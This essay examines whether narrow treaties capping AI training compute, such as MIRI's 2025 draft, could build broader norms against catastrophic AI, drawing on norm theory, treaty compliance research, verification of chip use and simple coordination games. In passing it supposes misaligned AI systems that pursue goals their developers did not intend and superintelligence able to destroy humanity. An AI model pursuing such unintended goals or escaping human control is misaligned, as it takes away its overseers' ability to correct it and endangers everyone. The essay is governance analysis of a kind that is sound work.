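# Can narrow international agreements on AI development build wider norms against catastrophic AI?

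## What does it mean for a narrow AI agreement to build a norm?

A narrow international agreement on artificial intelligence is an agreement between states, binding or not, that limits one defined activity and leaves most of the field unregulated. Several proposals would limit training, the stage at which a developer runs huge quantities of data through specialized chips to produce an AI model. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations this takes, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations), and a training cap forbids any run above a stated amount. No government has signed an agreement with such a cap. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a full draft treaty written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit that regards superintelligence,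 meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, as a threat to human survival. The treaty would cap training at 10^24 FLOP, about a quarter of the compute used to train the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1.

The direct purpose of a cap is to stop dangerous systems from being built. Some people hope it would also lead governments, companies and the public to see reckless AI development as wrong in general, including the kinds that no treaty mentions. The wider norm is the expectation that no one builds or uses AI in ways that risk catastrophe. The testable claim is that states' adoption of a narrow agreement makes this norm stronger than it would otherwise have been, and that the norm covers acts the agreement leaves legal.

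### Rules, norms and stigma

A norm is a shared expectation about what a type of actor ought to do, backed by approval and disapproval. In *International Norm Dynamics and Political Change*, a widely used account of how norms spread among states, Finnemore and Sikkink (1998) distinguish norms from other rules by this shared moral judgment of what actors ought to do. States can create a legal rule by adopting it through the proper procedure without creating a norm, which exists only to the extent that people hold it.

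A state can obey a rule without any sense of obligation, perhaps because it gives up nothing by complying or because it fears retaliation. *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, a web page that accompanies the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, relies on motives of this kind in its case for a ban. It argues that leaders who expect superintelligence to kill them and their children will keep to a treaty, and that a leader who doubts the danger will not want to challenge a coalition of frightened great powers. Such prudence and deterrence might well work, and could sustain a ban for decades without anyone thinking it wrong to break it.

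A norm can also bind states that signed nothing. No treaty in force for the United States or Russia outlaws every use of nuclear weapons, yet Tannenwald (2005), in *Stigmatizing the Bomb*, argued that a de facto prohibition on using them first has restrained governments since 1945. She calls it a taboo, which is a norm so strong that actors hardly consider breaking it, even when doing so would benefit them. In her account, the taboo is the belief about non-use, which helps explain the non-use itself. Finnemore and Sikkink treat norms as varying in strength and in how many actors share them. "Building a norm" therefore means making it stronger or more widely shared, and an agreement could do some of this and still fall far short of creating a taboo.

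The disapproval that backs a norm can become stigma, which attaches to a weapon or activity and to those who engage in it. *Stigma Management in International Relations* (Adler-Nissen, 2014) applies the sociologist Erving Goffman's concept of stigma to states. In her account, a state is stigmatized only when others label it, tie the label to a stereotype, separate "them" from "us", and then take away status or material benefits.

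It also matters whether stigma attaches to a technology or to the actors responsible for it. In *The potential stigmatizing effect of the Treaty*, a study of the 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons, Sauer and Reveraert (2018) note that most writers speak of stigmatizing the weapons and not the states that hold them. They think this makes little sense, since the purpose is to change what those states do. Similarly, general unease about giant AI training runs changes little until it attaches to the governments and companies that carry them out.

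Spillover is an agreement's effect on conduct or attitudes beyond what it legally covers, or among states that have not joined. Early theorists of European integration also used the word. Finnemore and Sikkink recall that these theorists expected cooperation on technical tasks to change participants' attitudes and identities. A training cap could spill over from large runs to other dangerous acts, or from members to outsiders, and one kind of spillover would not prove that the other had occurred.

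### Three wider norms

"Catastrophic AI" covers several dangers, and the norms against them are often run together. They forbid different things to different people.

Under one such norm, it is wrong to build superintelligent AI that no one can control, whatever the developer intends. The norm's best-known expression is the Statement on Superintelligence of late 2025, which called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely. About 68,000 people signed it, according to *From Slaves to Synths?* (2026), a legal study of superintelligence. In *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence*, Miotti (2026) has since urged governments to turn the demand into law.

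Another is a norm against using AI for mass harm, such as designing a pathogen or attacking a country's power grid. This norm concerns how AI is used, and the system itself might be quite ordinary. The remaining norm would keep humans in charge of grave decisions, especially the decision to launch nuclear weapons. A military could already breach it by handing that decision to a program far short of superintelligence.

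The goal of keeping humanity in control of AI is easily confused with the goal of prohibiting superintelligence. A 2026 guest commentary for RUSI, the British defense think tank, moves directly from the first to the second, presenting prohibition as a sure way of keeping control. A prohibition would remove one way of losing control, but a military's general staff could still delegate decisions to AI.

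A training cap bears most directly on the norm against uncontrollable superintelligence. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of its draft treaty says that the opening article bars members from developing AI that may lead to superintelligence, and that thresholds on training are the first attempt to formalize that broad ban. A cap is less closely connected to the norm against mass harm. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could keep the ability to restrain AI, describes a regime that would let people keep running existing models, on the ground that these are not catastrophically dangerous. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) defends limits on large training runs as perhaps more feasible between distrustful states than finer-grained rules, but expects substantial danger to come from running or further adapting existing models. Scher and colleagues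 argue that a halt would also curb misuse, because the most capable tools for it would never be built. But a cap would have this effect even if no one's view of acceptable use changed. A training cap does not address human control of grave decisions.

### From a line to a wider norm

A narrow agreement builds a wider norm only if four things happen. States must agree on a rule, the rule must let everyone tell whether an actor is complying, breaking it must become shameful, and the shame must extend to acts the rule does not cover. Each step depends on the ones before it, so the whole sequence is much less likely than any single step. If each step had an even chance once the earlier ones had succeeded, all four would happen one time in sixteen.

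The chain from agreement to norm can fail at the start, because states may never reach an agreement. Scher and colleagues concede that the political will for the agreement they propose does not exist.

Even if states agree on a compute cap, people may not be able to see when it is crossed or care that it was, since a number like 10^24 is not repugnant in itself. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) collected strict caps from four proposals, and they range from 10^24 to 10^27 FLOP, a thousandfold spread, so no single figure stands out as the natural point at which training becomes reckless. A fixed cap would also allow more capable models over time. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a training run at the cap after three years could match one that used 27 times the cap at the start.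 A norm might still form despite these problems. Tannenwald points out that the line between nuclear and conventional weapons was not natural either, and that people had to create it and then defend it as smaller warheads blurred it. But the public could recognize the use of a nuclear bomb more easily than a training run that exceeded a compute cap.

A visible line may carry no shame, and this looks to me like the weakest point in the AI case.

 

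Owning chemical or biological weapons brings a state disgrace, whereas *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025), a paper on failures of coordination, observes that leading in AI brings prestige and that restraint can look like weakness. Such prestige can be hard to remove. Sauer and Reveraert describe nuclear-armed governments that see their arsenals as a mark of superiority, and quote Boris Johnson's warning that a Britain without its nuclear submarines would become "a kind of military capon". Adler-Nissen found that when states are shamed, some accept the stigma and reform, some reject it, and some treat it as a badge of honor. In *Prospects for AI safety agreements between countries*, an early study of a possible US-Chinese deal on training runs, Guest (2023) doubted that stigma and social pressure move powerful countries as much as campaigners believe.

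In the last step, the norm widens as shame attaches to building dangerous AI, not just to exceeding the cap. This might not happen, and a company that built something dangerous just under the cap would then feel no shame and face no reproach. The rule might even make such acts look permitted. The nuclear precedent is mixed. Tannenwald reports that revulsion at using nuclear weapons came to cover all of them, including small battlefield ones, but never stopped the nuclear powers from keeping them.

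### What would count as evidence

No one can observe a norm directly, but there is indirect evidence of norms because people who break them feel a need to explain themselves. Finnemore and Sikkink give the example of American land mines in South Korea. The US government took trouble to explain why it had to keep using them, which it would have had no reason to do without an emerging norm against mines. They also insist on defining a norm separately from the behavior it is supposed to explain. Otherwise the argument is circular, because it uses states' restraint as proof of the norm that is supposed to explain that restraint.

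If a training cap were building a norm, four signs should appear:

- Violators hide what they did or make excuses for it, for instance that the run served some exempt purpose, instead of announcing it with pride.
- Other states condemn them, and treat them worse afterwards.
- States hold back where the act is legal and would pay, as when a government declines to build a dangerous system by a new method that needs less computation than the cap allows.
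- Non-members keep to the limit although nothing compels them.

These signs deserve unequal weight. Secrecy alone may show only a fear of sanctions, since smugglers hide from customs officers without feeling any shame. An excuse is better evidence, because it appeals to a standard that the speaker expects the audience to share. Condemnation from an ally is stronger evidence than condemnation from a rival, because the ally has more to lose by speaking out. The conduct of outsiders must be interpreted with particular care in the AI case, because Scher and colleagues would have members withhold chips from non-members, impose sanctions and, in the last resort, disrupt their projects. A country that cannot buy the chips will respect the cap whether or not it agrees with it. Restraint where an act is both legal and profitable is the strongest evidence of a wider norm, but also the hardest to document,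 since a project that nobody started leaves few records beyond the minutes of the meeting that rejected it.

### Why compliance proves little

Mere compliance is not on that list because states may comply with a treaty only because it requires little of them. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, illustrated the problem with a story about school orchestras. A school board member wants to know whether cutting rehearsals by 75 percent has done any harm. She attends concerts in her own district and in a better-funded one, hears few wrong notes in either, and concludes that rehearsals are a waste of money. But her orchestras may have switched to easier pieces. States likewise choose which treaties to write, and they seldom put much work into ones they expect to break.

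The board member needed a measure of difficulty. For treaties, Downs and colleagues propose the "depth of cooperation", which is how far a treaty requires states to depart from what they would have done without it. Suppose a country would have trained a model with U operations without the treaty, and the treaty caps training at C. The depth for that country is U − C if U is larger than C, and zero otherwise. If the cap were a thousand times the largest run anyone plans, every country would comply and the depth would be zero.

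States also choose which treaties to join, and they tend to join those they would have obeyed anyway. This selection effect makes treaties look more effective than they are. Von Stein (2005), in *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?*, compares it to a drug trial in which the sick choose to take the drug and the healthy decline, so comparing the two groups is not a reliable way to measure the drug's effect. She studied a commitment under the International Monetary Fund's treaty not to restrict payments abroad for things like imports. An earlier analysis had found signatories up to 27 percent less likely to impose such restrictions. In von Stein's data, which covered as many as 133 countries from 1967 to 1997, the share of future signatories with restrictions dropped from 70 to 31 percent about four years before they signed. Most of the change in conduct had come before the commitment, and she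 found little effect of the commitment itself after adjusting for the unobserved reasons that lead states to sign.

However, the Fund usually pressed countries to remove their restrictions before signing. Some of that early change may have been a requirement for signing, which would make it an effect of the treaty even though it came first. Timing can therefore rule out some explanations, but it can't establish which one is correct.

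Reverse causation is a further problem, since the norm may produce the treaty. Tannenwald traces the nuclear taboo in large part to a worldwide protest movement and to non-nuclear states, which pushed for it despite long American resistance. AI could follow the same order. The Statement on Superintelligence called for a prohibition before the MIRI draft, which Scher and colleagues present as a picture of what that prohibition would look like in practice. Guest thinks a serious US-Chinese agreement would have to wait for a "risk awareness moment", a point after which concern about extreme risks is high enough to make drastic measures possible. If he is right, the alarm that produced a training cap would also, by itself, make people less tolerant of reckless AI, so the cap and the norm would emerge together even if the cap did nothing to build the norm.

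Even when a norm existed before a treaty, the treaty can still strengthen it. A movement can win a treaty and then use it to shame the next government. To detect this effect, researchers need a record of what states considered acceptable before they signed, and some comparison with states that were just as alarmed but had no treaty.

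## How would a cap on training runs work, and who has proposed one?

A language model starts as a huge set of adjustable numbers, called parameters, with random values. During training, chips run trillions of words of text through the model, repeatedly measuring how badly it predicts the next word and adjusting the parameters to reduce the error. A common rule of thumb puts training compute at six operations per parameter for each token, or word fragment, of text. A model with 100 billion parameters and 10 trillion tokens of training text would take about 6 × 10^24 FLOP, six times the cap in the MIRI draft. Developers choose the number of parameters and tokens before a run begins, so they can tell whether it will exceed a cap.

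### Why limit compute?

A treaty against dangerous AI would ideally limit what AI systems can do. MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* explains why the institute chose to limit training compute instead. Developers find out what a model can do only after training it, and by then a dangerous model might be impossible to contain. A compute limit applies before the model exists.

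Compute is also a rough guide to a model's ability. Researchers have documented "scaling laws" that let a company use small experiments to predict a much larger model's error on text. But nobody has a reliable way to infer from that error what the model will be able to do. The laws also assume that algorithms and data stay the same, and both have been improving quickly.

Outsiders can check compute more easily than they can check software. The largest runs need thousands of specialized chips, which are expensive, use a lot of power and come from a handful of factories. A limit on compute therefore mainly restricts rich organizations, and a high enough threshold doesn't affect hobbyists.

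The measure has gaps because developers can improve a finished model with further training, or by letting it compute for longer on each question. Researchers understand these gains less well than those from the initial training. Draft treaties also differ in how they count operations, which chips perform faster at lower precision. One draft from 2023 counts 32-bit operations. The MIRI draft counts either the 16-bit equivalent or the raw total in whatever format the developer used, whichever is higher, so that developers can't get a larger allowance by switching to lower precision. Both drafts set their cap at 10^24 operations, but they do not forbid exactly the same runs.

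### From chips to operations

The MIRI draft measures hardware in units of one NVIDIA H100, a chip designed for AI work. An H100 can perform about 10^15 operations a second at 16-bit precision, so 16 of them can perform about 1.6 × 10^16. A week has roughly 600,000 seconds, so the 16 chips can perform about 10^22 FLOP in a week. Reaching 10^24 FLOP would take them about 100 weeks, or roughly two years.

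Scher and colleagues arrive at nearly the same figures, 7.3 days and 730 days. They assume that a real run achieves only half of a chip's peak speed, but also that the developer uses 8-bit arithmetic, which doubles the peak. Their calculations for clusters of other sizes assume that chips remain equally efficient when many of them work together:

| H100 chips | Time to reach 10^22 FLOP | Time to reach 10^24 FLOP |
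|---|---|---|
| 1 | 117 days | 32 years |
| 16 | 7 days | 2 years |
| 100 | 28 hours | 117 days |
| 1,000 | 3 hours | 12 days |
| 10,000 | 17 minutes | 28 hours |
| 100,000 | under 2 minutes | 3 hours |

The MIRI draft would leave clusters of up to 16 H100s unmonitored. A cluster of 16 cost around $500,000 in 2025. Someone with one could reach 10^22 FLOP in a week but would have to run it continuously for two years to break the ban.

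A cap of 10^24 FLOP is low by industry standards. MIRI estimates that a run of that size costs around a million dollars. Scher and colleagues count between 50 and 100 models that had exceeded the cap by mid-2025, and MIRI cites an estimate that about 30 had used more than ten times as much compute, beginning with GPT-4. The cap is deep in the sense that Downs and colleagues use for treaties, because a company planning a run of 10^26 FLOP would have to cut its compute by 99 percent.

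The cap is this low because no one knows how much compute it would take to train a superintelligence. MIRI compares this to driving through fog toward a cliff at an unknown distance, where the right response is to brake hard. MIRI admits its number is a gamble and expects negotiators to revisit it.

### The proposals before 2025

Miotti (2023), in *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, offered one of the first complete treaty texts. States would prohibit AI systems above 10^24 FLOP, the "Moratorium Threshold". Above 10^21 FLOP, the "Danger Threshold", developers would have to show that they follow safeguards such as outside audits and risk assessments. The parties would meet at least once a year to review the thresholds, which Miotti expected them to lower as training became more efficient. They would also test emergency plans for halting a dangerous training run, and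 negotiate the creation of an international agency to enforce the rules. The agency could lift the moratorium if it found compelling evidence that people could build and deploy human-level AI and superintelligence safely.

This text bans possession and use as well as development. Read literally, it would require states to withdraw any existing model above the threshold. The MIRI draft lets people keep using such models, which makes it easier to accept but would also let a company keep selling a product it would be forbidden to build again.

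Guest's 2023 study, cited in the previous section for its doubts about stigma, centers on an agreement he calls CHARTS, short for "Collaborative Handling of Artificial intelligence Risks with Training Standards". Under it, the United States and China would prohibit training runs likely to produce powerful misaligned systems, meaning ones that pursue goals their developers did not intend. They would identify risky runs by signs such as size or the use of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts. Inspectors and mechanisms built into chips would check compliance, and members might have to stop exporting chips to nonmembers.

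Guest also estimated how likely such an agreement would be and how long it would take. He assumed that officials and the public in both countries were already alarmed about extreme risks, and that at least ten people were working full-time to promote the agreement. Under those conditions, he gave a 60 percent chance that the United States and its allies would settle informally on what they wanted and, if they did, a 70 percent chance that serious negotiations with China would follow. Together, these estimates imply about a 40 percent chance of serious negotiations. He based both on his own judgment because he found no good data on how often states conclude proposed agreements.

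He had more evidence for the timing. He looked at five overlapping groups of past agreements, including nuclear arms control deals and multilateral security treaties, whose average negotiating times ranged from 2.9 to 9.4 years. Agreements in which richer countries without nuclear weapons accepted international inspections took the longest. His weighted average was 4.5 years. He shortened this to about four years from the moment of alarm to signature, with a range of two to eight, because he expected frightened leaders to negotiate quickly. He thought it about 70 percent likely that countries would be mostly following the agreement within six months of signing it.

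Guest thought that alarm in only one of the two countries might be enough for a cap, since the worried country could compensate the other for joining. But a government that accepts a cap in return for trade concessions has not come to believe that large training runs are wrong, and it might well resume them when the concessions end.

*International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) makes a milder proposal. It recommends a treaty with a compute threshold above which developers would face compulsory audits of their models, information security and management. An international network of AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test advanced models, could pause a project if it judged the risks unacceptable. Developers could legally cross the threshold as long as they submitted to oversight. People might then come to disapprove of dodging an audit or defying an order to pause, but they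 would have no reason to disapprove of large training runs as such.

### What the MIRI draft would do

Scher and colleagues published their draft in November 2025 and presented a shorter version at an AI safety conference in 2026. MIRI issued a plain-language summary the same year. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, a closely related text on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, sets the same limits on training in its Article IV.

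The draft adds two further limits to its cap of 10^24 FLOP:

- Members would prohibit post-training above 10^23 FLOP. Post-training is further training of a model that already exists, and the draft applies the term to all training of models that predate the agreement.
- Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need advance approval and would be subject to monitoring.

The separate post-training limit deals with models already in circulation. Anyone can download the parameters of many large models. Governments cannot realistically recall them, but they can stop people from using large clusters to make those models much more capable.

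To get approval for a run in the monitored range, a developer would have to hand over its code and give inspectors supervised access to its data. American and Chinese inspectors at the site would both have to consent in writing. The developer could use only techniques on an approved list. An international technical body could pause the run if the model showed worrying abilities. The body could also grant exceptions, even above the cap, for purposes such as medicine and self-driving cars.

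The cap is only one part of the system. Within 120 days, members would have to place every cluster of more than 16 H100-equivalents in a declared facility. They would monitor chip factories, track new chips to their destinations, and check how the chips in declared facilities were being used. They would also restrict research into more efficient general-purpose training, training spread across many small sites, and better AI chips. Otherwise, researchers could keep finding ways to build more capable models under the same cap. Research on particular applications, such as drug discovery, would remain unrestricted.

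An Executive Council would sit at the top, initially made up of the United States and China, each with a veto. Other members could recommend amendments but could not adopt or block them. This would suit quick decisions by the two leading AI powers, but it may be less helpful for building a norm, because other countries would be living under a rule they could not change. Scher and colleagues themselves worry that states may think it unfair if inspectors treat some facilities more strictly than others.

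The draft's annotations link most of its provisions to earlier treaties. For a numerical cap, Scher and colleagues cite the Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974, which limited American and Soviet underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons. For a limit below what states already have, they cite the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, under which the naval powers scrapped dozens of large warships. The short-notice inspections follow the Chemical Weapons Convention. They also cite the ban on blinding laser weapons as a case in which states acted before a dangerous technology had matured, though that ban does not stop anyone from testing such a laser or making one by accident. They say that precedents show states can put a mechanism in place, but do not settle whether it would work for AI.

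### How narrow are these proposals?

The simplest cap would be a size limit on training runs and a way to check it, but all of these proposals are more complex. CHARTS comes fairly close because it deals mainly with training runs, but it forbids runs based on how dangerous they are and treats size as a warning sign.

Miotti's proposed treaty goes much further, banning human-level AI, superintelligence and "other forms of highly dangerous" systems, whatever compute they require. Its preamble names uncontrolled AI and human misuse as sources of catastrophe. The parties would also promise to negotiate in good faith to end any AI arms race.

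The MIRI draft pairs its cap with a purpose clause, which states the danger the treaty is meant to prevent. In the preamble, members express alarm that superintelligence would lead to the death of everyone. Article I bans developing superintelligence "by any means", and members also promise not to permit activities that materially advance toward it. A state that built superintelligence with a tenth of the permitted compute would therefore break the treaty even though it stayed under the cap.

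Such a broad promise is hard to apply by itself. The draft defines superintelligence as AI capable of planning and carrying out the destruction of humanity, and no inspector could safely test for that. A government accused of working toward it could deny doing so. The cap gives other states something to measure. If a developer exceeds the limits without authorization, the draft requires members to presume that it is trying to create superintelligence.

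By signing the MIRI draft, governments would declare that reckless AI development is wrong, at least for superintelligence, whereas a bare cap would leave people to reach that general conclusion themselves. If a norm against superintelligence then grew stronger, it would be hard to tell whether the cap, the purpose clause or the inspections were responsible. The draft has much less about the use of ordinary AI for mass harm and human control over military decisions, so a stronger norm in those areas would be better evidence of spillover.

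The complete MIRI draft barely qualifies as a narrow agreement, because it regulates chips, factories and researchers as well as training. But Scher and colleagues do not expect states to adopt it all at once, and they propose starting with much narrower steps. First, the United States and China would jointly renounce certain uses of AI, including being the first to launch AI-driven cyberattacks on critical infrastructure such as power grids. They would then exchange confidential information about powerful systems and notify each other of large training runs. They would negotiate a cap only after that.

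### What the drafters say about norms

The drafters rely mainly on verification and deterrence, and refer to norms only in passing. Scher and colleagues discuss norms most directly in their notes on research restrictions. They observe that most researchers want to obey the law and keep their jobs, so pushing dangerous research "outside of accepted social norms" would probably have a large effect. They also suggest that leaders could present the reporting of hidden chips as a patriotic or humanitarian duty. In a footnote, they raise the possibility of treating the deliberate pursuit of superintelligence as a crime against humanity.

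All of these remarks describe how an individual scientist might come to feel ashamed of certain work. That could matter a great deal, because Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading companies have only about 5,000 technical staff. The draft relies on self-interest and the threat of punishment to influence governments. Guest did expect that if people in one country began to act with great caution about misaligned AI, people elsewhere would take the danger more seriously. Such caution would not require a treaty, although a treaty that involved major sacrifices would be a conspicuous form of it.

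One objection is that states lack the political will for such a deal, which Scher and colleagues concede. MIRI replies that the will for a policy is often missing until it suddenly appears, perhaps after a crisis or a surge of public support. That is a fair point, but it attributes the change in attitudes to events before the agreement and does not show that the agreement itself would change anyone's mind.

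### Could anyone check a cap?

A norm depends on others being able to see violations, and to verify a cap, states would first have to find the chips. Scher and colleagues consider this easy for the biggest sites. A data center with 100,000 H100s occupies a large area, gives off heat and needs heavy power lines that satellites can photograph. They think intelligence agencies could probably also find sites with about 10,000. They are unsure about sites with 1,000 and expect the search to become quite difficult below 100. For smaller sites, states would have to rely on sales records, interviews, whistleblowers and inspections at 24 hours' notice.

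New chips are easier to track. NVIDIA designs most AI chips, the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures around 90 percent of the most advanced processors, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print their finest circuits. Inspectors could start with these companies, though China is building its own supply chain.

Inspectors would then need to distinguish training from ordinary use. Chips exchange far more data with one another during training than when running a finished model, so slow connections between chips can make large training runs impractical while still allowing ordinary use. Inspectors could also rerun a sample of an operator's declared work and check whether the results match. If these methods were not enough, the remaining option would be to switch the chips off and have inspectors confirm that they stayed off.

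The low cap makes violations harder to detect. A thousand H100s could reach 10^24 FLOP in 12 days, and Scher and colleagues doubt that detection would work for a site of that size. They estimate that smugglers have already brought between 100,000 and 1 million H100s into China. Even at the lower figure, one percent of those chips would be enough for a secret run above the limit. MIRI acknowledges that a run of 10^26 FLOP on 100,000 chips would be much more noticeable, but that a cap that high might permit something dangerous. It also concedes that inspectors probably could not reliably monitor clusters as small as 16 chips.

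Verification may become harder still. In *The Closing Window* (2026), Peter Barnett, a co-author of the MIRI draft, lists 15 developments that could take away governments' ability to restrain AI. They fall into four groups: governments lose track of chips, compute thresholds stop working, someone builds a catastrophically dangerous model, or restraint becomes politically impossible. Barnett rates four as reversible, including the political influence of AI companies and states' refusal to accept inspections. He considers six difficult to reverse and five almost impossible.

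The five include the creation of a catastrophically dangerous model, even if its developer never releases it. Training a leading model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, but a few chips can run it afterward. The parameters of the largest openly available models take up about a terabyte, roughly what a laptop's hard drive can hold. A government that deleted such a model could not prove to its rivals that no copy survived. Once such a model existed, a cap on training would not be enough, and states would also have to police the use of small clusters everywhere.

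Barnett's ratings are one researcher's judgments, and he works for an institute that wants a halt. His argument about copying does not depend on them, because software is plainly easier to duplicate than a warhead. He also argues that no one knows where the points of no return lie, so governments may recognize them only after passing them. If Guest is right that a deal would take around four years from the moment of alarm, leaders who wait for an unmistakable warning could end up with a cap that no longer restrains much.

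For this reason, *The Closing Window* recommends steps for governments to take before they agree on any limit. They could record where chips are, require new chips to report their location, keep chip manufacturing concentrated in a few places, and make companies disclose what their models can do. These measures are far less burdensome than a halt and would make a later cap easier to enforce. Governments could adopt all of them and still regard the largest training runs as a source of national pride.

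## How could a limited rule strengthen a wider norm?

Proposals for training caps contain little about how a cap would change attitudes. Scholars of law and international relations have offered several explanations of how limited rules in other fields might do so. More than one could apply to the same treaty, but they predict somewhat different conduct once the treaty exists, so researchers could in principle tell them apart.

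### Focal points and bright lines

A focal point is a solution that parties converge on because it stands out and each expects the others to choose it. The economist Thomas Schelling set out the idea in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1980). In one of his informal experiments, he told people that they and an unseen partner could each have whatever they claimed from $100, as long as the two claims added up to no more than $100. Of 40 people, 36 claimed $50. In another, participants played commanders who wanted to avoid a clash and had to draw a boundary on a map without consulting each other. About six in ten drew it along the river. The others' lines were scattered across the map and hardly ever matched.

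Schelling thought enemies find limits in war in much the same way. Each side can guess that the other has the rule "no gas" in mind, whereas "some gas" leaves open how much, where and against whom. He concluded that limits reached without open negotiation have to differ from the alternatives in kind, not just in degree.

Schelling favored simple limits, but a training cap is hard to set that way because compute varies continuously and nothing special happens at 10^24 FLOP. Treaty negotiators can talk to each other, though, and a number may stand out simply because they wrote it down. Schelling observed that negotiators gravitate to round numbers and precedents, and that even a parallel of latitude served as a stopping place in Korea. But he also warned that a bargainer who retreats from 50 percent to 49 looks like someone who will keep retreating. If members raised a cap from 10^24 to 2 ×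 10^24, even for a good reason, others would ask why they should not raise it to 3 × 10^24. A ban on superintelligence is the simple kind of limit Schelling favored, but nobody knows at what point a developer would cross it.

A narrow rule can have a wider effect by marking out a category. Schelling argued in the same book that an agreement to suspend nuclear tests, or even a long discussion of one, would probably strengthen the understanding that nuclear weapons are a class apart. In his Nobel lecture, *An Astonishing Sixty Years*, Schelling (2005) made a similar case for the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty. He called it "nominally only about testing", but thought that ratification by nearly 200 countries would greatly reinforce the convention against using the weapons. Governments would see one another treat everything nuclear as special, so a leader who later considered a nuclear act other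 than testing would expect others to see it as crossing a line.

If this is happening, people should object even to harmless members of the class. Schelling gives an example from the 1970s, when someone proposed generating clean electricity by setting off tiny thermonuclear bombs in underground caverns. American arms controllers and energy analysts unanimously dismissed the idea and saw no need to explain why. The AI equivalent would be unease about a huge training run for weather forecasting, even if the treaty made an exception for it. However, a training cap defines the class as large training runs, which might leave out a small, efficient and dangerous system.

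### Law as a signal

McAdams (2000), in *A Focal Point Theory of Expressive Law*, applied Schelling's idea to legislation. He argued that a law can change what people expect others to do, and so change their behavior, even without the threat of punishment. If drivers had no custom about which side of the road to use, the government could create one just by announcing a side.

McAdams cites two laboratory experiments on such announcements. In one, pairs of players had to choose the same option out of three, and a suggestion from the experimenters raised the success rate from 40 to 98 percent. In the other, players in groups of four coordinated 17.8 percent of the time without a message, and 78.9 percent of the time when one randomly selected member could tell the others what he might choose.

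Those players had no reason to disagree, whereas *Testing the Focal Point Theory of Legal Compliance* (McAdams and Nadler, 2003) used a game in which each player wants the other to back down, but both do badly if neither does. Messages that highlighted one outcome tended to produce it, even when a random mechanical process had selected the message. This is encouraging for a treaty that contains a somewhat arbitrary number. There is little comparable evidence from outside the laboratory, and *Coordinating in the Shadow of the Law*, a later study of the same theory, describes the effect as exceedingly difficult to test in the field.

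A law can also convey information. *Why Do People Obey the Law?*, a University of Chicago Law School summary of McAdams's later work, describes this as his second explanation of how law works without force. If the United States and China gave up their largest training runs by treaty, other countries might infer that the governments closest to the technology found it frightening, and that inference would apply to more than the banned runs.

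Coordination alone is still not a norm, because it doesn't depend on people approving or disapproving of what others do. McAdams calls it a convention, which people follow because nobody gains by being the only one to depart from it. Conventions can acquire moral force over time. A country's choice of which side of the road to drive on is arbitrary, but people now regard a driver on the wrong side as reckless.

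### When would a signal be enough?

A simple game shows the uses and limits of a signal. Two states each choose either to restrain their AI development or to race. If both show restraint, each gets a payoff of 4, and if both race, each gets 2. If only one races, it gets 3 and the other gets 0.

Let p be the probability that the other state holds back. Restraint is worth 4p on average, and racing is worth 3p + 2(1 − p), or p + 2, so restraint is the better choice when p is above 2/3. If each government thinks the other has an even chance of holding back, both will race and get 2, although both would prefer the 4 they could have had. A treaty that raised their confidence to 80 percent would make restraint worth 3.2 and racing 2.8, so both would hold back without any threat of punishment.

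Suppose instead that racing alone is worth 5. Racing is then worth 3p + 2 on average, which is more than the 4p from restraint, whatever the value of p. A government would race even if it were certain that the other would hold back. McAdams accepts this limit and says sanctions may be necessary where people do better by defecting whatever others do.

Other changes to the payoffs move the threshold:

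| Change to the original game | Restraint is best if p is above |
|---|---|
| None | 2/3 |
| Restraining alone pays −4 | 6/7 |
| Racing alone pays 5 | No value of p is enough |
| Racing alone pays 5, minus a penalty of 2 | 2/3 |
| Racing alone pays 0 | 1/3 |

The government in the second row thinks falling behind would be a disaster, so it would need to be about 86 percent sure that its rival would comply. McAdams compares this to air traffic, where a crash is so bad that pilots might not trust everyone to follow a rule the government had merely announced. In the fourth row, a penalty makes cooperation possible where expectations alone could not. The penalty could be a trade sanction, or shame if governments minded it enough.

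In the last row, leaders believe that a state would gain nothing by winning the race because it could not control what it had built. The web page for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* relies on leaders believing something like this. Evidence of danger changes the payoffs, whereas a treaty mostly changes what each side expects the other to do.

Real rivals also have unequal payoffs. *The Focal Point Theory of Expressive Law*, a book chapter, cites the economists Crawford, Gneezy and Rottenstreich, who reported in 2008 that even minute differences in payoffs can cause large failures of coordination. Some legal scholars doubt that signals matter much. Nadler (2017) discusses one of them, Frederick Schauer, who argues that when law changes what people do, it is almost always because of its power to coerce.

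### The norm life cycle

Finnemore and Sikkink describe a slower process with three stages. In the first, advocates whom they call norm entrepreneurs try to persuade governments that an accepted practice is wrong. One was Henry Dunant, a Genevan banker who was at the battle of Solferino in 1859. He helped found what became the Red Cross and promoted the first Geneva Convention, which protected wounded soldiers and medical staff.

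If the advocates persuade enough states, the norm reaches a tipping point and a norm cascade begins, in which each new adherent makes others more likely to follow. Governments now join because others have. They may want to look legitimate, to fit in, or to think well of themselves. In the final stage, people internalize the norm and take it so much for granted that they stop arguing about it.

Finnemore and Sikkink's main example is women's suffrage. Twenty states gave women the vote between 1848 and 1930, and about 48 more did so in the next 20 years. Before 1930, no country acted without strong pressure from its own suffrage organizations, but afterward countries acted without it. This change in which countries acted, and why, is better evidence of a cascade than the speed of adoption, which could reflect some event that affected every country at once.

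Finnemore and Sikkink suggest tentatively that a norm rarely tips, or begins to spread rapidly, before a third of states have adopted it. By May 1997, 60 states, or about a third, supported a ban on anti-personnel land mines, and they count 124 states behind the treaty that December. Yet they concede that nobody has a theory of why norms tip or a way to predict when they will. Finding the tipping point in a past success is much easier than knowing whether a campaign with 50 states behind it is about to tip or stall.

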